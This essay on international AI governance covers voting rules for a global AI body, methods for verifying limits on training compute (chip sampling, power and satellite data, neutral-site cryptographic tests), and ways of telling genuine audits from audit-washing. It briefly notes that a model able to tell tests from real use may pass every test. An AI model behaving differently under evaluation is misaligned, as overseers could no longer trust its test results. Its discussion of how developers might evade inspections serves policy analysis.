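The American position rules out a world regulator for now, but other countries could still agree on notification, shared tests or certification. A club without the United States could set conditions for selling AI in its members' markets, though it would have much less influence over what American companies did at home.

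### Who would have a say?

If a body gave every country one vote, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have as much influence as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Many votes would also go to governments that don't hold fair elections. Weighting votes by economic output would favour the countries that already control AI. Trager and colleagues accept that powerful states may demand extra influence as a condition of joining. The IAEA, for example, reserves ten board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

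Small clubs avoid some of these difficulties by leaving most countries out. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, has about 40 member governments and regional bodies, but roughly 200 jurisdictions have agreed to follow its rules. It can put countries that fail its reviews on a public list, which makes banks wary of them. Ho and colleagues point out that many non-members adopt the rules because they see them as in their own interest. That is partly true, but a poor country that wants to keep its access to foreign banks has little choice. An AI club that controlled the supply of chips would have similar power over a country such as Kenya.

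Even in a body where every country has a seat, voters can influence decisions only through several intermediaries. A Kenyan who objected to a testing standard would have to persuade a member of parliament to press a minister to instruct a diplomat, who could still be outvoted.

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane argued that it is a mistake to judge global bodies by the standards of a national democracy, because there is no worldwide electorate. They identified seven mechanisms that could restrain the people who hold power. Superiors can dismiss officials, member states can supervise an organisation, funders can withhold money and courts can enforce the law. Customers and investors can go elsewhere, similar organisations can criticise one another, and bad publicity can damage a reputation.

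By this measure, an AI certifier could be quite accountable. Its members could replace its director and cut its budget, and other experts could criticise its audits. However, governments, funders and investors control most of these mechanisms, while patients at the Nairobi hospital would have to rely on publicity. Jennifer Rubenstein, in *Accountability in an Unequal World* (2007), suggests that someone else can sometimes impose a penalty on behalf of people too weak to do so. The EU, for instance, could restrict a model after an attack in Kenya. But such a surrogate chooses which victims to help, and the victims it neglects can't replace it.

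In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that AI governance, even when it produces good results, is legitimate only if the people subject to it have at least minimal democratic control over how decisions are made. Much of the existing global governance of AI fails this test. They add that a technical agency doesn't need its own elections if it carries out aims that a democratic process has set.

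One reply is that no global body passes such a test, so insisting on it would leave the companies and their home governments in charge, and they answer to even fewer of the people affected. Allen Buchanan and Keohane argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that a body can be legitimate without global democracy if it respects basic rights, does better than the realistic alternatives, and is open enough for outsiders to challenge it. Erman and Furendal could answer that bodies set up in an emergency tend to keep their original rules, as with the vetoes that the Security Council's five permanent members have held since 1945.

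The two positions are easier to reconcile for some tasks than for others. A scientific panel doesn't need voters' control, since nobody has to obey it. A body that cuts a country off from chips or markets needs a much stronger claim to represent the people this will harm.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a voting rule that AI negotiators could adapt. If its members can't agree unanimously to tighten limits on a chemical, they can still do so by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Poorer countries therefore can't be outvoted as a group, and neither can the countries that make most of the chemicals. For AI, the groups could be countries with frontier developers and countries without them. Only a few countries have frontier developers, so the United States and China could probably still block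 a new standard together, but neither could impose one on everyone else.

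## How states could check each other's AI oversight

Countries can agree on a standard for AI, but they will hesitate to follow it if they suspect their rivals don't. Verification is how one country, or an international body, finds out whether another country is following an agreed rule. Some methods, such as studying satellite images, need no permission. Checking most AI rules also requires the inspected country's cooperation, because nobody can see from outside what a data centre is computing.

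Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) were also cautiously optimistic in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. Both forecasts depend on equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet.

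### One rule in six steps

Suppose the United States and China agree that no developer in either country may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations without an independent safety review. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act use the same threshold, and War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* examines a similar agreement between the two countries. Verification would work as follows:

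1. The two governments agree on the limit, the chips it covers, and what makes a reviewer independent.
2. Each government declares its large data centres, its chips, every planned run above the limit, and the safety review for each run.
3. Inspectors check these declarations against the chips, the computing records and the reviewer's evidence.
4. Each government looks for data centres and training runs that the other has not declared.
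5. If something doesn't add up, the inspectors ask for an explanation, and then for more access.
6. If the explanation fails, the governments respond in a way they settled in advance, such as suspending chip sales.

The wording of the rule matters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a limit can apply to the total number of operations or to the speed of the hardware, and that the agreement must list the types of chip to track. The rule also has to count all stages of a model's training together, or a developer could stop just below a limit of 10²⁶ operations and then continue training the model under a new name. Baker and colleagues add that a country can fully comply with a technical rule without making anyone safer, for example if a model trained below the limit turns out to be dangerous.

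### How visible a forbidden run would be

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, contributed much to the idea of verifying AI rules through chips. His 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, assumed that an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.16 million chip-days. Real runs often use less than half of a chip's top speed, so the table also shows the figures at 40 per cent. The power column uses Nvidia's rating of up to 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight of these chips and excludes cooling.

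| Length of run | Chips needed at full speed | Chips needed at 40 per cent | Power at 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39,000 | 96,000 | 123 megawatts |
| 100 days | 11,600 | 29,000 | 37 megawatts |
| One year | 3,200 | 7,900 | 10 megawatts |

A training run that finished in 100 days would use about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes. Satellites could spot a site of that size from its cooling equipment and power lines. But a developer could spread the run over a year in a building that looked like an ordinary data centre, or divide it between several buildings. Each newer chip does more work, so the developer would also need fewer of them.

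Even at a known site, electricity use can't show whether a run broke the rule, because a model that has had a safety review would use the same hardware and draw the same power as one that hasn't.

### Catching a run by sampling chips

Shavit proposed building software into the chips that would, at random moments, copy the part of the model in a chip's memory and store a short fingerprint calculated from it. The developer would separately store a full record of the training run, including the data, the settings and earlier versions of the model. Inspectors would later read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the record of the training run that produced each one. They could then repeat parts of the training to test whether the record was genuine.

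Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, and a developer crosses the limit and performs another 10²⁶ operations over the following year. That takes at least 3,200 chips, or 3.2 per cent of the total. If each chip saves a fingerprint about every ten days, roughly 95 per cent of the chips used will hold one after a month. Inspectors who pick a chip at random therefore have about a 3 per cent chance of finding evidence of the run, and checking 76 chips in a year would give them a 90 per cent chance of catching it. In a country with ten million chips, they would need about 7,600 checks for the same chance.

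These numbers are manageable. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could police a limit ten times lower across ten million chips worldwide, even if the chips were three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Ten million was more than five times the world's stock of chips in 2022, but sales have grown so fast since then that there may now be more than ten million.

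However, the sample is useful only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips. Shavit wanted the countries that make advanced chips to track each one from the factory, which is feasible because very few companies make them. But hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the security features his design needs. Advanced chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and he had no reliable way to tell this work from AI training. Some chips would have to be exempt, so a developer could try to hide a forbidden training run on those.

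### What else inspectors could use

| Means | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre accounting | Whether declared chips match sales | Could begin now for new chips | Misses older and smuggled chips |
| Satellite and power data | Large sites and changes in their activity | In use | Can't show what a site computes |
| Site visits | Which chips are present, and signs of tampering | Usable now | Slow, intrusive and not continuous |
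| Records from chips or network devices | Which work the chips did | Needs several years of development | Skilled attackers might falsify them |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites and plans to deceive | Usable with little preparation | People may lie or fear punishment |
| Cryptographic tests | Whether a claim is true, without revealing the model | Early versions exist | Expensive, and hard to apply to training |

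*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site visits as deployable now. Cheaper methods could reduce the number of visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one in which trusted servers measure how quickly a chip replies to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. The method is new but barely intrusive. It could reveal that someone had moved a chip to another country, but not what they were doing with it.

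Inspectors could monitor what chips are doing through features built into the chips or through separate devices attached to them. New built-in features would take years to design and spread, and a rival government could not easily check a modern chip for secret functions. Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices that record the traffic between chips. Older factories can make these devices, the two governments could build them together, and a focused effort might produce them in a few months. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty and cost of installing them on a large scale are still unknown.

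According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), the start-up Amodo Design repeats parts of a data centre's work to check that it is running an approved model, and another start-up, Lucid Computing, is writing software to report whether a chip is training a model. Neither method would find an undeclared data centre.

A secret run needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the quickest methods to set up, but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. An engineer in an authoritarian country would also risk far more than the OpenAI researchers who lost their jobs.

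### What the inspectors could confirm

Suppose China declares a reviewed run at a data centre with 30,000 chips. Inspectors count the chips and calculate that they could have worked for three million chip-days over 100 days. The developer's records account for 2.4 million. In the other 600,000 chip-days, at 40 per cent efficiency, the chips could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. They may have been idle or under repair, so the inspectors would ask for maintenance logs. Similar gaps at five data centres could add up to a forbidden run.

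The inspectors could also confirm that a reviewer had tested the model from the declared training run and had received the agreed access. They would learn much less about whether officials had pressed the reviewer to approve the model. They also could not find every copy of the model, because anyone who steals one can run it elsewhere with far less computing power than it took to train.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) suggests that a complete pause in training would probably have to rely on shutting down data centres, with inspectors and satellites to check, because better tools aren't ready. David says he is not an expert, but the point is sound, because it is easier to confirm that a data centre is switched off than that it is doing only permitted work.

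### Proving a claim without revealing the model

Neither government would hand its best model to the other's inspectors, so Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard. The developer would first give the inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. It would later send the encrypted model and training records to the neutral site. Computers there would check that the files matched the code, so the developer could not swap in a safer model. They would then run the inspectors' secret tests and release only the results, without showing the inspectors the model itself.

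Part of this technology now exists as a prototype. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves a particular model produced a particular reply. Such proofs would help confirm that the model a reviewer tested is the one the public uses. Anyone can check a proof in about 17 seconds, but producing it takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much computing as the reply itself. If inspectors asked for proofs of one reply in every thousand, chosen at random afterwards, total computing would rise by 7 to 9 per cent.

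Anthropic said such proofs could help verify "AI pacing requirements", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). But the rule in the example is about how a model was trained, which FlashProve does not prove. Its makers also warn that their paper, mathematical proofs and working code may not match exactly.

### Why behaviour is harder to verify than computation

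The review rule is easier to verify than a rule that no model may help attack a power grid. Computation can be measured, and it takes chips, electricity and time. A model's behaviour depends on what people ask it and which tools they give it, so inspectors can test only a tiny share of the possible situations. A model that breaks the rule in one situation out of 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 random tests, and a model that can tell tests apart from real use may pass every test.

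Arms inspectors could usually measure something physical. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, which had identical first stages. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by the neutrons they gave off. Inspectors can't take a similar measurement of a model's weights to learn how it will act, and researchers can't yet reliably determine this by examining the model's internal workings.

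States can agree on a procedure, such as a review with specified tests and a specified level of access. They could then verify that the review happened, but they would still have to trust that its tests were good enough.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors who check only what a country declares can miss a secret weapons programme, as happened in Iraq. Iraq had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. That material was in order, but Iraq was also secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

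The programme was discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. A defector and foreign intelligence told them where to look. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq had chosen an enrichment method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War, and few foreign analysts had been looking for it.

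In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, which more than 140 countries have since put into force. These countries must declare more of their nuclear work, including some research and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can take samples from surfaces and visit undeclared places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building at a site they are already inspecting. The agency could already request a special inspection when its other information was insufficient, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. But when it requested one in North Korea in 1993, the government refused.

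An AI agreement would need similar rights from the start, because inspectors who checked every declared chip could still miss a forbidden training run in the next building. Iraq's choice of method is also a warning, because a developer might train a model in a way the treaty's negotiators had not thought of.

AI inspections would differ from the IAEA's nuclear inspections in several ways. In 2003 IAEA inspectors found particles of enriched uranium at a workshop in Tehran even though Iran had renovated it, whereas a developer can delete a model without leaving physical traces. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon, and that figure hardly changes, but the computation needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. The IAEA also concentrates on countries that don't have nuclear weapons, while AI inspectors would have to enter data centres in the two strongest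 military powers. The START treaties are a closer precedent, because American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases under them.

### The inspection right that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state. The accused country can't refuse. The treaty organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected country may protect secrets by covering equipment, switching off computers or letting inspectors choose rooms at random, but it must show in some other way that it is complying.

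No member has ever requested one of these challenge inspections. A government that accuses another may have to reveal how it got its information, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. Members have preferred to ask for explanations privately. The right to request one may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure that, and decades without use make the right politically harder to exercise.

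An AI agreement could avoid this problem by requiring a set number of random inspections each year, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation. It would also need shorter deadlines than the chemical weapons treaty, which lets a country wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive before letting them into the site. In that time, a developer could delete every relevant file. Removing 29,000 chips would be much harder, so records stored securely on the chips would be especially valuable.

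### Would rival powers accept inspections?

Espionage is probably the biggest obstacle to states inspecting each other. In early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. More inspections would have made violations easier to detect, but would also have given inspectors more chances to spy. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI treaty might exempt military data centres for the same reason. The exemption would make the treaty easier to sign, but a government could then carry out a forbidden training run in one of those centres.

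Automated tests at a neutral site would reduce the risk of spying but not remove it. War on the Rocks warns that even a series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, and that better AI will later extract more from the same data. It proposes separating evidence of compliance from other secrets and letting the inspected country check what the inspectors keep. Nobody has shown that this works against a determined government. China also distrusts Western technology for this purpose. Free Times reports that China rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking chips and disabling them remotely.

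Some critics also fear that governments would use chip controls to watch or coerce their own citizens. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposal under which chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. It compares these rules to American controls on addictive medicines, which few people consider tyrannical. The comparison works for paperwork and site visits, especially since the rules would not cover home computers. It is less convincing for a provision that would eventually let either the US or the Chinese government halt work on the chips. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such action.

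Efficiency gains will make forbidden runs harder to find. If the computation needed to produce the same abilities halved each year, a run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth of that in three years. It would need about 3,600 chips and less than 5 megawatts for 100 days, and governments would have to lower the limit to keep covering it. Chip sampling could still work, since eight times as many checks in a country with ten million chips would take only about 60 inspectors. A secret site of that size would be much harder to find from space.

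Harack and colleagues accounted for this by assuming that efficiency would improve quickly and that developers could spread training over many small data centres. They still expected verification to work, but only if inspectors covered small sites as well as large ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also considers monitoring research. Monitoring might slow the efficiency gains, and few people can currently do such research. But governments would then be deciding which ideas scientists may pursue, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

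No inspection system can help if a major power refuses to take part. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicted before the September summit that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommended using export controls to put pressure on China. Washington opposes a global regulator. A War on the Rocks article acknowledges that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint, and suggests that the two governments might start by warning each other of large training runs without agreeing to limit them. That would give each less reason to fear a surprise, although a country that expected to gain a lasting lead would have little reason to join.

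Governments can develop the tools before they agree on a treaty. The United States could use location checks to enforce its existing export controls, and learn how people try to evade them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by American, Chinese and European researchers, calls for joint research on methods that both sides could trust. Such research commits neither government to anything. Starting early matters because the equipment will take years to build and test, and a crisis might leave the two governments only months to negotiate.

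## Tests that separate oversight from its imitation

A company can hire auditors, publish their report and assign a board committee to read it, and still be free to ignore all the findings. From the outside, this looks much like oversight. Researchers who study auditing have described how such imitations arise, and New York City's experience with hiring software shows that they can arise even when a law requires audits.

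### Rituals of verification and audit-washing

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1999), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, studied how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. He argued that people expected more from audits than auditors could deliver. For example, an auditor who can't judge a surgeon's skill can still check that the hospital has a procedure for reviewing surgeons. The audit then reassures the public whether or not the surgery is any good. It may also do harm, because the hospital starts to value whatever auditors check.

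Critics asked what makes these effects last. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, points to the audit trail, the records people keep so that someone can check their work later. Keeping these records gradually changes the work. If a safety team at an AI company expects auditors to count completed checklists, it may spend its time completing them.

*AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a German Marshall Fund paper by Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu, popularised the term "audit-washing" for using an inadequate audit to claim credit for meeting a standard or obeying a law. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and how much they had examined, and people had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to read the report.

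Audit-washing can happen even when a government is involved. The US Federal Trade Commission often requires companies that have violated people's privacy to hire an outside assessor. One assessment suggested that Google was complying perfectly, although courts had ruled against the company several times in the same period. Such assessments are weak because they compare a company's conduct with its own goals. The White House Accord's "as intended" test has the same weakness.

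Goodman and Tréhu still think that audits could do for algorithms what financial audits did for business. Independent audits became standard in American financial markets only after Congress required them in the 1930s, which suggests that AI audits also need a law requiring them.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. An employer that uses such software to screen or rank applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the software favours people of a particular sex or race. The employer must also post the results online and tell applicants about the software.

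The auditor compares how often the software selects people from each group. If it passes 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio under 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. However, Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that reports a ratio of 0.5 has still complied.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the required information. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the employers sampled hire graduates of Cornell University, so the figures may not apply to other kinds of work.

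These numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no audit online might:

- not use this kind of software
- not know about the law
- have decided that the law doesn't cover its software
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit and be hiding it
- have sent its notices to applicants by email or post
- have put the documents where the students didn't look.

Employers have wide discretion to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The law covers software that replaces or "substantially" assists human judgement, for instance when its score counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much weight each said it gave the score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance",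 meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer is following the law or breaking it.

Some employers appear to have hidden bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but in a related study, people who work in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8, although it may have stopped using the software in the city.

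An employer with bad audit results has a good reason to hide them. Publishing them would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the fine for not publishing. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at about $547,500 a year, assuming a single violation that lasts all year.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent the software from another company, so they and their auditors usually cannot see how it works inside.

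In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

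The law made audits compulsory but let employers decide whether it applied to them, and nobody had to act on a bad result. Farley and Lansang (2025) argue for compulsory AI audits by professional auditors who follow established standards under government supervision. Their proposal would address more of these problems than simply requiring audits, but someone would still have to decide what happens after a failed audit.

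### Eight questions to ask about any scheme

The table turns the parts of oversight into eight questions. An outsider should be able to answer them from a law, a published contract or the overseer's accounts. A company that keeps the relevant contract secret can't expect outsiders to assume a favourable answer.

| Question | Pass condition | How much it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and can dismiss the overseer? | A body outside the company does both, and the company has no veto | By degree |
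| Who pays? | The company can't cut the overseer's income after a bad report | By degree |
| Who sets the scope? | The company can't exclude a relevant subject | Necessary |
| Can it get what it asks for? | It has a right to models, records and staff, and someone other than the company settles disputes | Necessary |
| Can it report without permission? | It can send its findings to the public or an authority without the company's approval, and can say if the company has removed anything important | Necessary |
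| Must anyone act on a finding? | A body outside the company can order a correction, and must answer serious findings by a deadline | The power is necessary, the deadline matters by degree |
| Who holds the overseer to account? | An elected body or independent court can question and correct it, and a second body re-checks some of its work | Necessary for democratic oversight |
| Can the company leave? | The company can't lawfully carry on without the overseer | Necessary |

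A condition is necessary if a company could hide or ignore a serious fault when only that condition is missing. Suppose a company suspects that its new model can break into hospital networks. If it sets the scope, it can exclude hacking. If it controls access, it can withhold the version of the model that can hack, and if it controls the report, it can delete the finding. If nobody outside the company can order a correction, it can release the model anyway. If it can withdraw from the arrangement, it can do so the day before the report is due.

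How an overseer is appointed and paid affects how hard it looks for problems, but other rules can partly make up for a bad arrangement. Frequent re-checks can make it in an auditor's interest to be honest, even when the company picks the auditor, although the Gujarat researchers doubted that such reforms would work well on their own. A company has a bigger advantage if it can dismiss its overseer without having to accept a replacement, because it can then escape oversight altogether.

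The eight questions test an overseer's powers and independence but not its competence, so an agency could pass them all and still use bad tests. Manheim, Martin and colleagues propose a permanent board to keep audit standards up to date, like those in accounting and aviation (*The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, 2025). They think fixed standards would soon become obsolete, and that standards written by the industry would lack credibility. Such a board would help with competence, but it could not make a company accept an audit or fix the problems auditors found.

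### How the current schemes do

The next table applies the questions to seven schemes as they stood in early December 2026. "Partly" means a scheme meets some of the condition but leaves a significant gap. "Unclear" means the available accounts don't settle the answer, which doesn't imply that anyone is concealing it. The answers for Anthropic cover only its agreement with METR, and those for California and Illinois describe audits that have not started.

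| Scheme | Outside appointment | Secure pay | Scope | Access | Free to report | Outside action | Accountable overseer | No exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Unclear | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic and METR | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's pilot | No | Unclear | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| California's licensed verifiers | Partly | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Partly | No |
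| Illinois's audits | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| EU powers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Network of government institutes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | Partly | No |

The accord does worst, partly because it leaves nearly everything to later contracts. Kumari describes only one duty to act on a finding, which falls on a committee of the company's own board, and nobody outside the company can enforce it.

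Anthropic's agreement with METR is the best of the voluntary arrangements, and it passes the tests for pay and publication. It and OpenAI's pilot both partly pass the test for access, but OpenAI's assessors can see far less than METR's staff can at Anthropic. Neither arrangement requires anyone outside the company to act on a bad report, and no law would stop either company from ending its arrangement.

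Illinois requires audits but doesn't vet the auditors, while California vets auditors but doesn't require audits. Illinois is rated only "partly" for outside action because its attorney general has no duty to respond to a finding. California hasn't published its criteria yet, so it is too early to say what its verifiers will be able to see or report.

The EU's scheme is the only one without a "no" or an "unclear". It gets "partly" for outside action because the European Commission has no deadline for answering a warning. It also gets "partly" for exit because a developer can use a model internally or stay out of the European market. The table records powers on paper, not whether the Commission will use them well.

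The institutes in the international network pass the tests of appointment and pay because governments run and fund them, but they fail the test of access because membership doesn't give them the right to see unreleased models. The EU is also a member, but its powers come from its own law.

Ranking the schemes by how many tests they pass would be a mistake, because a scheme that passes seven is still weak if the company can leave whenever it likes, and one that passes three may be the only one that produces useful evidence this year.

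### Four hard cases

Suppose an AI company irrevocably puts $500 million into a trust that chooses the company's evaluators. The evaluators can examine anything, publish freely and block a release, and the company can't change the rules without the trust's consent. This would be stronger than any current voluntary scheme, and it would be wrong to dismiss it just because the company designed it.

An outsider would need to know who could go to court if the company broke its promise. If only the company and its shareholders could sue, they could agree not to enforce it. American state attorneys general can enforce the terms of charitable trusts, and a similar power here would make the promise much harder to escape. The founders might still move their staff and chips to a new company that had made no such promise. An enforceable promise would be real oversight of one company, but not democratic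 oversight, because voters would have no say over how much risk the trust accepted.

The questions work least well for a captured public agency. Such an agency can have secure funding, every legal power and inspectors whom no company chose, and still never find anything serious. To detect the problem, someone has to compare its findings with those of another body, so the pass condition for accountability includes re-checks.

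New York's comptroller made this kind of comparison when his staff re-checked the hiring audits. The agency seems to have used poor procedures, and there is no evidence that employers had captured it, but a re-check can expose either fault. A re-check works only if the second body is willing to embarrass other officials. The comptroller is elected separately from the governor and the mayor, and City & State (2026) reports that he has also criticised the state government for lacking an effective system to manage its own use of AI.

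Secrecy makes a comparison like this much harder. For example, the voluntary review framework that President Trump ordered in June was confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked him in September to publish the framework. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether officials are applying it strictly, leniently or differently to each company.

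A company can commission a rigorous audit that nobody is required to act on. Facebook, now called Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 after pressure from Congress and campaigners. Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, led it. In a harsh 89-page final report, published in 2020, the auditors called some of Facebook's decisions to leave up posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights".

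Facebook decided which of the auditors' proposals to adopt. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied that the company would adopt more of them but not all. Rashad Robinson, who led the campaign group Color of Change, compared the audit to a road map without a vehicle. Facebook did agree to hire a senior official for civil rights, and Murphy later wrote that the audit had produced important results.

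Goodman and Tréhu accept that Facebook's auditors were independent but still see a risk of audit-washing, because no standard defined failure and failure had no consequences. The audit was honest and gave the public useful information. It would become an imitation of oversight only if Facebook used it to argue that the company was already under outside control.

An inspectorate in an authoritarian state might meet all five necessary conditions. In China, for example, companies must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before launching a public chatbot that could influence opinion. They can't choose a friendlier inspector or refuse to cooperate, and officials can order a service to close. If the inspectors are competent, they may well stop a dangerous model that a voluntary scheme would have missed.

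This is oversight, but it isn't democratic. Chinese citizens can't vote out the people in charge, and the courts are not independent of the ruling party. The 2023 rules that require the assessments also require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so the same officials who check for dangerous capabilities can punish a company for letting its chatbot discuss a forbidden subject. Accountability matters more as an inspectorate gets stronger, because a stronger one can do more harm.

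Foreign governments would also have trouble relying on the inspectorate's findings. If it reported that a Chinese model was safe, the United States could not count on a free press or an independent court to check the report, so it would need its own way to verify the claim.

### Would strict tests throw away useful schemes?

Supporters of voluntary audits can object that perfect oversight doesn't exist, and that partial schemes find real faults in the meantime. Bogen (2025) makes this argument well in *Assessing AI*. A company's own staff have the best access and can fix problems early. A reasonably disinterested outsider can confirm that the company does what it claims. Only a fully independent investigator can ask any question and publish any answer. Bogen concludes that no single type of review can do all of this, so a healthy system needs several.

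The US government reached a similar conclusion. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the Commerce Department's NTIA, recommended a mix of internal and independent reviews and said that legal requirements might also be necessary. Among the companies NTIA consulted, Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, while OpenAI preferred voluntary commitments on testing.

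Bogen is right about the value of partial schemes, and the eight questions don't imply that anyone should abolish them. A company-run audit that finds a way into hospital networks is useful even if it fails every question. The answers determine what the company may reasonably claim about the audit. It could honestly say that outside experts tested the model for three weeks on subjects the company chose, but it would be misleading to say that the company is subject to independent oversight.

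The more serious risk is that a partial scheme will delay a better one. Three advocacy groups that the agency quotes, Accountable Tech, AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argue that systems based mainly on auditing tend to strengthen the leading companies and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law. Manheim and colleagues also think industry-led audits can undermine other efforts.

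Whether a partial scheme is worth having then depends on how long it delays the law. Suppose ten dangerous flaws appear each year, of which a voluntary scheme would catch three and a law would catch six. Without the scheme, the law would take effect in two years. Over those two years, the scheme catches six flaws that would otherwise get through. But for each year it delays the law, three flaws get through that the law would have caught. The scheme therefore does more good than harm only if it delays the law by less than two years.

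Nobody knows how much the current schemes will delay legislation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) observes that the White House seemed to move towards government scrutiny of models in June and then, with the accord, towards letting companies police themselves. That fits the fear that voluntary audits will replace a law. But the accord's layers could become a template for legislation, and OpenAI now supports compulsory audits. A company can show that it doesn't want its scheme to replace a law by supporting a specific bill that would bind it.

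Clear labels would also reduce the risk. Desai wants assessors to state in their audit reports what they examined, left out and found. A company could put its answers to the eight questions on the first page of each report, so that a hospital deciding whether to trust the model would not have to work out how independent the audit was.

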